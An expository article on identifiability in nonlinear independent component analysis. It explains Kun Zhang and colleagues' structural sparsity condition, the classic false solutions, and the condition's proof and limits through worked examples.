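# Structural sparsity: Kun Zhang's route to identifiable nonlinear ICA

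## Why nonlinear mixtures cannot be unmixed without further assumptions

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a family of statistical methods for recovering hidden variables from observations that mix them. In the usual illustration, several people talk at once at a cocktail party, several microphones record them, and the task is to recover the separate voices from the recordings alone. When every recording is a weighted sum of the voices, statisticians have long known the conditions under which this works. When the mixing is nonlinear, the independence of the voices is no longer enough to recover them, and a further assumption is needed. Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, proposed one such assumption, structural sparsity, which requires no labels and concerns only which hidden variables influence which observations.

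### The model and its Jacobian

The hidden variables are called sources, s1 to sn. An unknown mixing function f turns them into the observations, x = f(s). The sources are statistically independent, so their joint density is the product of their individual densities. In the basic version, there are as many observations as sources, f is smooth and invertible, and each data point is drawn independently from the same distribution.

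No method can recover everything about the sources. Their numbering is arbitrary, and if s1 and s2 are independent, then so are any function of s1 alone and any function of s2 alone. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) therefore requires that whenever two models produce the same distribution of observations, their sources agree up to order and an invertible rescaling of each source separately. A model with this property is identifiable. Identifiability is a property of the model, not of any algorithm, and it assumes unlimited data.

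Take two speakers whose loudness at a given instant is s1 and s2, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. One microphone stands between them and distorts the second voice, so that x1 = s1 + s2². The other stands beside the second speaker and picks up nobody else, so x2 = s2. The Jacobian of f is the table of partial derivatives, which show how far each recording moves when one source moves slightly:

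| | s1 | s2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 2·s2 |
| x2 | 0 | 1 |

The entry 2·s2 is zero when the second speaker is silent and nonzero otherwise. The support of the Jacobian is the set of positions whose entries are nonzero for at least one value of the sources. Here it contains every position except the lower left one, because the first speaker's voice never reaches the second microphone. The support therefore shows which speakers affect which microphones, but not how strongly or in what form.

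### Why linear ICA works

In the linear case, the observations are x = As, where s is the vector of sources and A is a matrix of fixed weights. Once the correlations between the observations are removed, only a rotation remains unknown. If the sources are Gaussian (distributed along a bell curve), that rotation cannot be recovered, because two independent Gaussian sources of equal variance form a round cloud of points that looks the same after any rotation.

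Two evenly spread sources form a square instead. Turning the square by 45 degrees makes it a diamond, whose coordinates depend on each other because at the far left corner the vertical coordinate has to be in the middle. Only quarter turns preserve independence, and these just swap the sources or flip their signs. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) uses the central limit theorem to explain how this works in practice. Sums of independent variables tend to be more Gaussian than their parts, so an algorithm can find the sources by looking for the least Gaussian combinations of the observations.

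Their short proof also shows the role of the Gaussian. If a rotation of the true sources also has independent components, the logarithm of its density is a sum of one-variable terms, so its mixed second derivatives are all zero. The rotation must therefore turn the diagonal matrix of second derivatives of the sources' log densities into another diagonal matrix. For Gaussian sources of equal variance, the diagonal entries are all the same constant, and any rotation meets this condition. For other densities the entries vary from point to point, so there is a point at which they all differ, and there only reorderings and sign changes meet it. The argument still holds if one source is Gaussian, but not if two are.

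Linear unmixing relies on the shapes of the sources' distributions, but a nonlinear function can give a variable any shape. Applying a variable's own cumulative distribution function (the probability of a value no larger than the one observed) to it gives a result spread evenly between 0 and 1, and applying the inverse of the Gaussian's cumulative distribution function to that result makes it Gaussian. With nonlinear unmixing, a component's shape is therefore no evidence that it is a source. More generally, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) proved in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* that there are always infinitely many solutions unless the mixing functions are limited. Finding independent components therefore no longer guarantees recovering the sources, as it does for linear mixtures of non-Gaussian sources.

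### Two false solutions

The older of the two standard counterexamples goes back to the statistician Georges Darmois in the early 1950s. It builds independent variables out of any data by taking each observation's conditional distribution given the earlier ones. For two observations it has two steps:

1. y1 = P(X1 ≤ x1), the proportion of first recordings that are no larger than x1.
2. y2 = P(X2 ≤ x2 | X1 = x1), the same proportion for the second recording, counted only among cases with the same first recording.

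Whatever the value of x1, y2 is spread evenly between 0 and 1. It is therefore independent of x1, and so of y1.

The construction fails even on an undistorted mixture, x1 = s1 + s2 and x2 = s2. When the total x1 is at most 1, the first step gives y1 = x1²/2. Given that total, s2 is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and x1, so the second step gives y2 = s2/(s1 + s2). (Totals above 1 have similar formulas.) For example, s1 = 0.2 and s2 = 0.6 give outputs of 0.32 and 0.75. The first output is a rescaled total volume, and the second is the second speaker's share of that total. The outputs are independent, but neither recovers a speaker's voice. Linear ICA would have separated this mixture, since evenly spread sources are not Gaussian, so the failure comes entirely from allowing nonlinear unmixing.

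If the analyst had started from the second microphone, the same construction would have returned s2 and then s1 exactly, but the distribution of the recordings gives no way to tell that this order is the right one. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that the analyst can also start from any smooth invertible remixing of the recordings, so almost any function of the data can appear as an independent component. Gresele and colleagues add that the construction yields independent outputs even when the true sources were dependent, so independent outputs are not evidence that independent sources exist.

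The second counterexample leaves the distribution of the sources untouched and scrambles their values. It first turns each source into a standard Gaussian, then rotates the resulting pair, and finally turns each coordinate back to its original distribution. In symbols, with F for the cumulative distribution functions of the sources, Φ for that of the Gaussian and R for the rotation, the map is

a = F⁻¹ ∘ Φ ∘ R ∘ Φ⁻¹ ∘ F,

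read from right to left. For the loudness values 0.2 and 0.6, the first two operations give about −0.84 and 0.25. A rotation by 45 degrees takes these to −0.77 and −0.42, and the way back ends at 0.22 and 0.34. Each new value depends on both speakers. Yet the new pair has exactly the distribution of the old one, because the rotation cannot change a round Gaussian cloud. A false mixing function that first reverses a and then applies f reproduces every recording.

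Every angle other than a multiple of 90 degrees gives a different wrong answer, so the wrong answers form a continuum. Knowing the distributions of the sources in advance would not help. In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) apply this result to generative neural networks. They conclude that a model with an unrestricted mixing function is unidentifiable if it gives its hidden variables one fixed distribution, whatever that distribution is.

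### Auxiliary variables

Between 2016 and 2020, the main remedy was to also observe an auxiliary variable u, a label, domain or time index that changes the distribution of the sources. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) generalized this approach in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*. They assume that the sources are independent given u and that f is the same for all values of u. Their examples of u include the time segment of a recording, the class label of an image, and the stimulus in a brain-imaging experiment. To estimate the sources, they train a neural network to distinguish real pairs (x, u) from pairs with u shuffled.

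A false solution now has to produce independent components for every value of u. Suppose that in a second session the second speaker never gets louder than 0.5. The total volume and her share of it were independent in the first session but are dependent in this one, so one extra session is enough to rule out this false solution. When the total is 0.4, her share can be anywhere between 0 and 1, but when the total is 1, it can't exceed one half.

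Ruling out all impostors requires a stronger assumption. For each value of u, the first and second derivatives of the n sources' log densities form a vector of 2n numbers. The theorem requires that, after the vector for one baseline value of u is subtracted from the others, 2n of the resulting difference vectors are linearly independent. Including the baseline, this takes 2n + 1 distinct values of u, which is five for two speakers and 21 for ten. It also means that every source's distribution must change with u, because a constant one would put zeros in its two positions of every difference vector, and 2n vectors confined to the other 2n − 2 positions cannot be linearly independent. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner single out this requirement as their only assumption that is neither weak nor natural.

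Khemakhem and colleagues derive a similar count in a different way. If u controls k parameters of each source's distribution, they need nk + 1 values of u, which is again 2n + 1 when u sets both a mean and a variance. The approach works when such data exist. In a simulation with five sources and 40 time segments of 1,000 samples each, their method reached an average correlation above 0.95 with the true sources, while three comparable models without u failed to find them.

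For a folder of unsorted, unlabelled photographs, u has a single value, so the theorem does not apply and both false solutions remain possible. Labels of the wrong kind help little. Zheng and Zhang (2023), in *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity*, give the example of images whose style varies while their content keeps the same distribution. A style label leaves the distribution of the content sources constant, which the theorem forbids. Some methods infer a substitute for u from clusters in the data or from the order of a time series, but the clusters or time order must then contain the information that the labels would have provided.

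### Restricting the mixing function

The other option is to restrict f instead of the sources. In a post-nonlinear mixture, the sources are mixed linearly, and each sensor then distorts its own sum. Jutten, Karhunen and colleagues (2003), in *Separation methods for nonlinear mixtures*, report that this model suits sensor arrays, satellite communications and many biological systems, and that algorithms can separate such mixtures by undoing the distortions and then running linear ICA. But the model lets sources interact only by addition. Even the small example above, x1 = s1 + s2², falls outside it, because s2 is squared before the two sources are added.

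Conformal maps, which preserve angles locally, are a second such class. Hyvärinen and Pajunen used them in 1999 to get identifiability for two sources, up to a rotation. In more than two dimensions, by a nineteenth-century theorem of Liouville, the class contains only the Möbius transformations, which are built from shifts, rotations, reflections, uniform scalings and inversions in spheres. There is little reason to expect a camera or a cell to mix its sources that way. Gresele and colleagues relax the condition and require only that the columns of the Jacobian be orthogonal, assuming that one source's influence is not fine-tuned to another's. This excludes many of the known false solutions, including the triangular ones, but as of 2022 nobody had shown that it excludes every false solution.

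### Kun Zhang and the case for simple mechanisms

Kun Zhang is a professor of philosophy at Carnegie Mellon University with an affiliation in machine learning, and the university's *Kun Zhang* page lists causal discovery, the inference of causes from data, as his main interest. *ICA with Sparse Connections* (Zhang and Chan, 2006) studied sparse mixing in linear ICA, and *ICA with Sparse Connections: Revisited* (Zhang, Peng, Chan and Hyvärinen, 2009) offered two methods for setting many of the connections between observations and sources to zero. The aim was to make the results easier to interpret and reduce their random error. Non-Gaussianity already made the linear model identifiable without sparsity, whereas identification in the 2022 nonlinear work depends on sparsity.

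In the 2022 paper, Zheng and colleagues argue that the effects of hidden variables should be sparse. They cite studies of ecological, gene-regulatory and metabolic systems in which active interactions are often few. They also take from physics the heuristic that a small set of laws governs complicated phenomena. Their example is Einstein's special relativity, which did away with the ether. In *Peacocks Eating Ice Cream*, a 2025 profile from Carnegie Mellon University, Zhang explains why he looks for hidden variables ("In scientific discovery, we always care about hidden causes"), but not why their effects should be sparse.

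The biological evidence is more relevant than the physical, because a system governed by few laws can still contain many influences. Gravitation is a single law, and under it every mass pulls on every other. Zheng and colleagues concede this with an example in which the sun's rays are the sources and the angles of shadows are the observations. The mechanism is very simple, but countless rays affect every shadow, so the support of the Jacobian is dense. A year later, Zheng and Zhang were even more cautious. They wrote that simplicity "may be a general rule in nature", but that sparsity could well fail for some of the sources, such as one or a few speakers in a crowded room.

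## The structural sparsity condition

Structural sparsity requires that different sources influence sufficiently different sets of observations. Despite its name, it doesn't limit the number of connections between sources and observations.

### Definition and equivalent form

Let Fᵢ be the set of sources that influence observation xᵢ, which is row i of the support. Zheng and colleagues assume that for every source k there is a set of observations Cₖ such that

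⋂ Fᵢ = {k}, with the intersection taken over all i in Cₖ.

Each speaker, then, must have a group of microphones that all pick her up, and no other speaker can reach every microphone in the group, though others may reach some. The groups may overlap, and the analyst does not need to know which microphones are in each one.

The condition is simpler to test by columns than by rows. Let Oₖ be the set of observations that source k influences. With two or more sources, the condition holds exactly when no source's set Oₖ lies inside another source's set Oⱼ. If a suitable group Cₖ exists, then any other source j fails to influence at least one observation in it. Source k does influence that observation, so Oₖ does not lie inside Oⱼ. Conversely, if Oₖ lies inside no other source's set, then Oₖ itself can serve as the group, because no other source influences every observation in it. In *DSReg*, Zheng,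 Klindt and colleagues (2026) list this column form as "Non-Inclusion". For sources already known up to a rotation, they require only that no two sets be equal.

With two sources and two observations, each source needs an observation that the other does not reach. That uses up both observations, so the condition holds only if there is no mixing. The earlier example, x1 = s1 + s2² and x2 = s2, fails because O₁ = {x1} lies inside O₂ = {x1, x2}. A third microphone would allow some mixing, since it could record both speakers while each of the other two recorded only one.

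Three sources can satisfy the condition with only three observations if they form a cycle:

| | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | yes | yes | no |
| x2 | no | yes | yes |
| x3 | yes | no | yes |

Every recording mixes two voices, but x1 and x3 share only s1, x1 and x2 share only s2, and x2 and x3 share only s3.

The same pattern works for any larger number of sources if each observation leaves out a different one. With ten sources and ten observations, the condition holds even though 90 of the 100 possible connections are present. But it fails for a structure with only 11 connections, in which each source reaches its own observation and source 1 also reaches source 2's, because the set of observations that source 2 reaches is then contained in source 1's set.

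### Other kinds of sparsity

In a sparse code, only a few sources are active in any one data point. Dictionary learning usually describes each data point this way, as a weighted sum of a few patterns from a long list. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces sparse autoencoders, which are used to interpret neural networks, back to this linear model. The active sources change from one data point to the next, whereas the support of the Jacobian describes the whole dataset. A speaker who rarely talks but reaches every microphone is active in few data points, yet has a dense column in the support. In the cycle, all three speakers may talk all the time, so the code can be dense even though the support is sparse.

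Anchor features are observations that only one source influences. If every source has an anchor feature, structural sparsity holds, because each anchor forms a group by itself. The cycle satisfies the condition without any anchors.

Lachapelle, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, assume sparse connections into the sources rather than from the sources to the observations. In their model, each source depends on only a few past sources or observed auxiliary variables, so the method needs a time order or auxiliary data. Zheng and colleagues credit this work with inspiring part of their assumptions and proof.

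### Counting connections

The simplest example of why differences between the sets can help is a linear mixture of Gaussian sources with equal variance. The true matrix A and its rotated versions give the data the same distribution, but a rotation can change the number of nonzero entries, and Zheng and colleagues propose choosing a version with the fewest.

With all weights equal to 1, the cycle has the matrix

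A = [[1, 1, 0], [0, 1, 1], [1, 0, 1]],

which has six nonzero entries. The first source reaches x1 and x3, and the second reaches x1 and x2. After a rotation of these two sources by a typical angle, each new source reaches all three observations, and the count rises to 8. At 45 degrees the new columns are (1.41, 0.71, 0.71) and (0, 0.71, −0.71). The two old contributions to x1 cancel in the second column, so the count is 7. It returns to 6 only at quarter turns, which just swap the sources or flip their signs.

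Such a rotation adds a nonzero entry for every observation that depends on only one of the two sources. At a special angle, it can also remove an entry for an observation that depends on both. In the cycle, it adds two entries and removes at most one.

When the sets are nested, a wrong version of the mixture can have as few nonzero weights as the true one. For example, the mixture x1 = s1 + s2, x2 = s2 has three nonzero weights. Rotating its sources by 45 degrees gives x1 = 1.41·ŝ1 and x2 = 0.71·ŝ1 + 0.71·ŝ2, where ŝ1 and ŝ2 are the new sources. This version also has three nonzero weights, so counting them can't rule it out, even though its first source is a rescaled sum of both voices.

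Rotating two sources at a time does not settle the matter for the cycle, however. Under its matrix A, every recording has variance 2 and every pair of recordings has covariance 1. The following triangular mixture produces exactly the same values:

- x1 = 1.41·ŝ1
- x2 = 0.71·ŝ1 + 1.22·ŝ2
- x3 = 0.71·ŝ1 + 0.41·ŝ2 + 1.15·ŝ3

It also has six nonzero weights, and it comes from rotating all three sources at once. Changing the cycle's weights would not help, because any covariance matrix of three variables has a triangular factor with at most six nonzero weights. With linear Gaussian data, choosing the sparsest matrix therefore cannot single out the cycle, even though the cycle satisfies structural sparsity.

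### Results for Gaussian sources

Zheng and colleagues prove two results for linear mixtures of Gaussian sources. Proposition 1 states that if structural sparsity holds, A is invertible, and the fitted matrix has no more nonzero entries than A, then the fitted matrix equals A up to the order and scale of its columns.

It can do so for the cycle only because of a further assumption that rules out cancellation. Whenever sⱼ influences xᵢ, every fitted source that enters into sⱼ must also influence xᵢ in the fitted model. The triangular mixture violates this assumption. Written in terms of that mixture's sources, s1 contains −0.41·ŝ2 + 0.58·ŝ3 and s2 contains the same terms with opposite signs, so they cancel in x1 = s1 + s2. Proposition 1 therefore excludes this false solution by assumption rather than by its number of connections. The nonlinear theorem makes a similar assumption.

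Theorem 2 replaces that assumption with a stricter requirement on the structure, and it also allows more observations than sources. The nonzero weights must come from a continuous random distribution, which makes exact coincidences between them infinitely unlikely. For every group of two or more sources, and for each source k in the group, the theorem requires

(observations the group reaches) − (rank of the overlap matrix) > (observations k reaches).

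The overlap matrix has a 1 wherever a source in the group affects an observation that another member also affects, and 0 elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues use its rank, the number of linearly independent rows, as the largest number of observations on which the combined influences can cancel. In their example, three sources together affect seven observations, the rank is 2, and the source in question affects four. The condition holds because 7 − 2 = 5 is greater than 4.

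If two sources share an observation, the condition requires each to reach at least two observations that the other does not. In the cycle, each reaches only one. The first two sources together reach three observations and the rank is 1, so the left side is 3 − 1 = 2, which does not exceed the two observations that each source reaches. Theorem 2 therefore correctly excludes the cycle. The same requirement excludes the rotated-Gaussian false solutions in the nonlinear case.

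Ng, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *On the Identifiability of Sparse ICA without Assuming Non-Gaussianity*, object that both 2022 conditions forbid one source's observations from forming a subset of another's, which they think may not be uncommon in practice. Their own theorem, for equal numbers of sources and observations, has three conditions:

1. Structural variability: the sets of observations that any two sources influence differ in more than one observation.
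2. Triangularity: reordering the sources and the observations can make A lower triangular, with only zeros above the diagonal.
3. Faithfulness: the covariances satisfy no equation beyond those that the structure imposes.

Under these conditions, the sparsest matrix that fits the covariances and meets the second condition is the true one, up to the order and signs of its columns. The first condition is also provably necessary for identification from covariances and sparsity. If two sets differ in a single observation, a rotation can produce an equally sparse matrix, as in the example with two microphones. If the two sets are equal, a rotation can even produce a sparser matrix.

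Their theorem covers some nested structures. Suppose that s1 reaches all three observations, s2 reaches only x2, and s3 reaches only x3. Structural sparsity fails because O₂ and O₃ lie inside O₁, but every pair of sets differs in two observations. The structure also constrains the data. Since x2 and x3 share only s1, and x1 consists of s1 alone, the variance of x1 times the covariance of x2 and x3 equals the product of x1's covariances with x2 and x3. The cycle, which fails the second condition, imposes only an inequality.

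Ng and colleagues prove that structural variability alone is strictly weaker than either 2022 condition. But triangularity excludes every mixed structure that satisfies structural sparsity. In an invertible triangular matrix, the last source reaches only one observation. Under structural sparsity, no other source can then reach that observation. Once that source and its observation are set aside, the same argument applies to the next source, and so on until no mixing remains. The theorem extends identification to new structures but does not cover the cycle.

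In simulations with ten sources and 1,000 samples, the accuracy of their method changed little as the share of Gaussian sources rose from 0% to 100%, while FastICA, a standard algorithm that relies on non-Gaussianity, became less accurate.

### How often the condition holds

Ng and colleagues note that nobody has access to the true process behind real data, which makes it hard to measure how widely such conditions apply. Zheng and Zhang therefore tested structural sparsity on random structures. For each pairing of a number of sources with a number of observations, they generated 50 matrices in which each entry was equally likely to be zero or nonzero. Matrices met the condition much more often when there were more observations than sources than when the numbers were equal, and the share that met it approached 100 percent as the number of observations per source grew. Even when few matrices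 met the condition for every source, a substantial fraction of the individual sources almost always met it.

A short calculation explains the trend. Source k's set lies inside source j's unless some observation hears k but not j. The chance of this is 1/4 for each observation, so all m observations fail to separate the pair with probability (3/4)^m. There are n(n − 1) ordered pairs of sources. The chance that the condition fails is therefore at most

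n(n − 1)(3/4)^m.

For ten sources, the bound is about 0.29 with 20 observations and 0.0009 with 40. With ten observations, it exceeds 1 and gives no guarantee. The average number of nested pairs is about five in that case, which fits the low pass rate. The number of observations matters as well as its ratio to the number of sources, since the bound falls to 0.0014 with 50 of each.

Even odds are the most favorable choice for this test. If each connection exists with probability p, an observation separates a given pair with probability p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. With ten sources, both sparse structures (p = 0.1) and dense ones (p = 0.9) would need about 122 observations to reach the bound that 40 give at even odds. Sparser random structures can therefore be less likely to satisfy the structural sparsity condition.

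Zheng and Zhang expect the condition to hold for photographs, which can have millions of pixels but only a dozen or so hidden concepts. They add that in some tasks researchers might select or construct observations to satisfy it. Adding an observation can never break the condition, because any observation that already separates two sources still separates them. But real connections are not independent of one another. Neighboring pixels often respond to the same sources, and pixels that all respond to the same sources separate no more pairs of sources than one of them would alone.

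Zheng and Zhang mention that loud sources may reach every microphone. A single such source breaks the condition for all the others, because every microphone they reach also picks up the loud one. The loud source itself can still satisfy the condition. In photographs, the overall lighting could have the same effect.

The 2022 paper also describes a film crew recording wild animals in a safari park. If the crew works in a narrow area and its microphones are close together, almost every animal affects almost every recording. An extra microphone in the same spot does not help, because it picks up the same animals. A barely audible animal counts as much in the support as a nearby one.

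In the sunlight and shadows example, the nearly parallel rays also have nearly identical sets of observations. Zheng and colleagues suggest that fully connected structures may matter less in practice because they are hard to interpret. This is a reason to prefer sparse structures, but it doesn't show that they occur in nature.

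## The theorem, its proof and a test of its premises

Structural sparsity describes only the true mixture. An identifiability theorem must also cover the fitted model, a second mixing function f̂ with its own sources ŝ that produces the same observations. Theorem 1 in the February 2024 version of Zheng and colleagues' paper connects the two with four assumptions.

### The assumptions

1. The mixing function f is smooth and invertible, and its inverse is smooth.
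2. Each row of the true Jacobian varies enough to span its support, and no real dependence cancels out everywhere in the fitted model.
3. The fitted Jacobian has no more nonzero positions than the true one.
4. The true mixture satisfies structural sparsity.

The fitted sources then equal the true ones up to order and an invertible rescaling of each.

The first half of assumption 2 is easy to satisfy with a nonlinear mixture. If x1 = s1 + s2², the first row of the Jacobian is (1, 2·s2). It equals (1, 0) when s2 = 0 and (1, 2) when s2 = 1, and these two vectors span the plane. For the linear mixture x1 = s1 + s2, the row is always (1, 1), so it doesn't span the plane, which is why the linear results needed separate treatment.

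The second half is the no-cancellation premise, which extends the assumption behind Proposition 1 to nonlinear mixtures. A fitted source now enters into sⱼ if changing it while holding the other fitted sources fixed would change sⱼ.

An analyst can always meet Assumption 3 by choosing the sparsest model that fits perfectly, because the true model is one of the candidates. The assumption therefore doesn't restrict the process that generated the data.

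A corollary narrows the remaining ambiguity by showing that the rescaling of each source is linear if f also preserves volume and the sources are Gaussian. The Gaussian assumption is unnecessary. When f and f̂ both preserve volume, the slopes of the rescalings multiply to 1 or −1 everywhere. Each slope depends on a different source, so the product can stay constant only if every slope is constant.

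### The proof

By the chain rule, the two Jacobians differ by a matrix T:

J_f̂(ŝ) = J_f(s) · T(s).

The entry of T in row j and column k is the derivative of the true source sⱼ with respect to the fitted source ŝₖ. Row j therefore shows which fitted sources sⱼ depends on. T is invertible because both Jacobians are. The aim is to show that each row has only one nonzero position, which would mean that each true source depends on a single fitted source.

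1. If sⱼ influences xᵢ, every fitted source that enters into sⱼ influences xᵢ in the fitted model.
2. The determinant of T is a sum of products, each with one entry from every row and every column. Because the determinant is not zero, at least one product contains no zeros. It pairs each true source with a different fitted source that enters into it.
3. By step 1, each partner influences at least the observations that its true source influences. The fitted support therefore contains a relabelled copy of the true support. It has no more positions than the true support, so the two match exactly.
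4. Suppose a second fitted source entered into s1, say the partner of s2. By step 1, it would influence every observation that s1 influences. By step 3, s2 would influence all of those observations too. The set O₁ would then lie inside O₂, which structural sparsity forbids.

Zheng and colleagues write step 4 with the groups Cₖ instead of the sets Oₖ, but the contradiction is the same.

Step 1 depends on assumption 2. Because the values of row i span its support, some weighted sum of them has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying that sum by a fixed matrix T gives row j of T. If each value of row i, multiplied by T, has nonzero entries only where the fitted model allows them, then so does row j of T.

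At each point, the true row times T(s) gives a permitted fitted row. But T(s) usually changes from point to point, and the argument needs a single matrix that works at every point. The no-cancellation premise assumes that such a matrix exists, with the same nonzero positions as T(s). Once the rows span their supports, this assumption is equivalent to step 1, so the proof assumes that step rather than deriving it from sparsity.

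The premise holds automatically when the true sources are fixed linear combinations of the fitted ones, because T is then constant and can itself serve as the fixed matrix. This covers rotations of standard Gaussian sources. For a nonlinear mixture whose Jacobian rows vary enough, structural sparsity and the choice of the sparsest model exclude every such rotation except those that only reorder the sources or flip their signs. The linear Gaussian cycle of the previous section had a false solution because its true Jacobian was constant.

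### More observations than sources

Theorem 1 requires f to be invertible with equal numbers of observations and sources. Theorem 3.1 of Zheng and Zhang relaxes this condition, requiring only that different source values give different observations and that the columns of the Jacobian be linearly independent at every point.

With 100 microphones and ten speakers, the two Jacobians have 100 rows and ten columns, so neither has an inverse. T is still a ten-by-ten matrix. If it were not invertible, the fitted Jacobian, which equals J_f·T, would have fewer than ten linearly independent columns, which contradicts the assumption. T is therefore invertible, and steps 1 to 4 apply as before.

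The theorem keeps the no-cancellation premise and the limit on the number of nonzero positions, although the limit appears in the accompanying text rather than in the numbered assumptions. The printed statement requires sufficient variation only in the first n rows, where n is the number of sources, but the proof needs it in every row because any observation may be the one that separates two sources.

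### Counting the entries of a false solution

The following check does not come from either paper and needs little more than counting. Let three standard Gaussian sources form the nonlinear cycle

- x1 = s1 + s2³
- x2 = s2 + s3³
- x3 = s3 + s1³

The cycle's Jacobian has six nonzero positions, and its determinant is 1 + 27·s1²·s2²·s3², which is always at least 1. The map is smooth and invertible on the whole space. Each row of the Jacobian has one constant entry and one varying entry, so its values at different points span its support. The cycle also satisfies structural sparsity.

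The triangular construction turns the same recordings into independent variables y1, y2 and y3. In the resulting model, x1 depends on y1 alone, x2 on y1 and y2, and x3 on all three. That makes at most 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 nonzero positions, no more than the true model has. But y1 is a rescaled version of s1 + s2³, which mixes two sources.

Only the no-cancellation premise excludes this model. Holding y1 fixed also fixes x1, but changes in y2 and y3 still move s1 and s2 along the curve where s1 + s2³ is constant. The effects of these two movements on x1 cancel at every point.

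Other structures give different counts:

| Structure | True model | Triangular model |
|---|---|---|
| Three-source cycle | 6 | at most 6 |
| Four observations, each omitting a different source | 12 | at most 10 |
| Ten observations, each omitting a different source | 90 | at most 55 |
| Four-source cycle | 8 | 9 in the best order |
| Three-source cycle, two different recordings of each pair | 12 | 15 |

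In the second and third rows, the triangular model has fewer entries than the true one, so choosing the sparsest model would miss the true one even with unlimited data. In one example with four sources, each observation is the sum of sⱼ + sⱼ³ over the three sources it includes. Steps 1 to 3 of the proof imply that any fitted model sparser than the true one must violate the premise.

Assumption 3 works better for the four-source cycle, where it excludes the triangular models even without the premise. (With cubes as above, one cube needs a minus sign to keep the mixture invertible.) Here x1 and x3 share no source, so they are independent. Starting the construction with these two gives rows with one, one, three and four nonzero entries. That makes nine in total, while the true model has eight.

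Extra observations can help in the same way. With two different recordings of each pair of speakers, the first two rows of a triangular model have one and two entries, and the other four generally have three each, for a total of 15. The true model has two entries in each of the six rows, for a total of 12. These comparisons do not prove that the true model is the sparsest of all, because they cover only triangular models and an analyst could remix the recordings in other ways before applying the construction.

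### Independence plays no part in the proof

Neither proof uses the independence of the sources. Both would work just as well if the speakers were answering one another.

The drawback of this generality is that the proof can exclude some wrong models only through the no-cancellation premise. One such model treats each recording in the three-source cycle as a source of its own, so that ŝ = x. Its Jacobian is the identity matrix, which has three nonzero positions, while the true model's Jacobian has six. ICA would reject this model because the recordings are dependent, but the proof doesn't use that fact.

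One could instead require the fitted model to have independent sources and satisfy structural sparsity. The first requirement excludes ŝ = x. The second excludes a triangular model with every permitted entry present, because the sets of observations its sources influence are nested. Theorem 1 imposes structural sparsity only on the true mixture, and step 1 of its proof no longer holds without the no-cancellation premise. Proving identifiability under both requirements would need a different argument that uses independence.

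### How mild the premise is

Zheng and colleagues describe assumption 2 as excluding a specific set of parameters and as almost always satisfied asymptotically. This description fits the part of the assumption that requires variation, since more data will include more values of the sources. The part that rules out cancellation concerns how two functions, f and f̂, are related, which a larger sample does not change.

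In 2023, Zheng and Zhang defended that half separately and called it "relatively mild". They argued that cancellation requires special values, and that the theorem needs only one suitable matrix among all those with the same nonzero positions as T(s). But when the rows span their supports, a matrix is suitable exactly when its nonzero positions satisfy step 1. The candidates all have the same nonzero positions, so either all of them are suitable or none is, and the choice among them gives no extra freedom.

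In 2026, Zheng and his co-authors compared the premise to faithfulness in causal discovery, the assumption that causal influences do not cancel exactly. Faithfulness would fail if, for example, a drug raised blood pressure directly and lowered it by the same amount through another route, so that the data showed no effect. Researchers usually accept the assumption because such an exact balance would be a coincidence.

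The analogy is weaker than it looks because faithfulness restricts the process that generated the data, whereas the no-cancellation premise restricts the relation between that process and a model chosen afterwards. In the triangular model, cancellation does not require a coincidence among the coefficients of the true mixture. The construction defines y1 from x1 alone, so the other fitted sources cannot influence x1. Analysts also cannot check the premise on a fitted model, because T involves the unknown true sources.

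The theorem therefore shows that sparse fitting recovers the sources if the fitted model contains no such cancellation. The three-source cycle is a counterexample to the stronger claim that every equally sparse model with the same distribution has the right sources.

### Independent influences

A second proposal from the 2022 project does not need a sparse Jacobian. It assumes independent influences, meaning that each source affects the observations in a way that is not tuned to the others. Zheng and colleagues give the example of the film crew in the safari park, where the animals do not coordinate their positions and speeds to improve the recording. The loudspeakers in a cinema violate the assumption because engineers adjust each one to the rest.

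Early versions of the paper claimed full identifiability from this assumption and two others. The Jacobian determinant had to factor into functions that each depend on one source, and the fitted unmixing function needed a Jacobian with orthogonal columns of equal length. The main text of the 2024 version drops the claim and describes the constraints as intuitions that may help but do not guarantee full identifiability. The appendix still contains the old result as Theorem 4, with a proof, and a passage on the experiments still cites it.

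The proof fails at an early step, where it tries to turn independent influences into an exact condition. It subtracts the mean from each column of the true Jacobian and then treats the columns as orthogonal. With two sources and two observations, the centred columns are (a, −a) and (b, −b), which are parallel and so cannot be orthogonal unless one is zero. The same problem arises with n sources and n observations for any n, because centring confines the n columns to a space of n − 1 dimensions.

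Assuming from the start that the Jacobian has orthogonal columns would not be enough either. Let the sources be a radius r and an angle θ, with x1 = r·cos θ and x2 = r·sin θ. The Jacobian has orthogonal columns and determinant r, which depends on only one source. If θ is uniform and r has the distribution of the length of a two-dimensional standard Gaussian vector, then x1 and x2 are independent Gaussian variables. A model that takes the recordings x1 and x2 to be the sources fits perfectly, and the Jacobian of its unmixing function has orthogonal columns of equal length. Theorem 4 avoids this example only by requiring the fitted Gaussian sources to have different variances, a restriction the paper presents as "without loss of generality".

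Such examples may be exceptional. Buchholz et al. prove identifiability for conformal maps in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*. For the wider class of functions whose Jacobians have orthogonal columns, their results suggest that certain families of false solutions do not arise in generic cases.

*Some Remarks on Identifiability of Independent Component Analysis in Restricted Function Classes* (Buchholz, 2023) gives a counterexample to an earlier identifiability result that is not named in the abstract. In the 2024 version of their paper, Zheng and colleagues thank Simon Buchholz for comments but do not explain why the claim changed. A connection is plausible, but these facts do not establish that his counterexample concerns independent influences.

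### Diverse influences without sparsity

*Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (Nguyen and Fu, 2025) offers another way to use differences between the sources' influences. The method needs many observations whose responses to the sources differ enough, but it requires neither independent sources nor zeros in the Jacobian.

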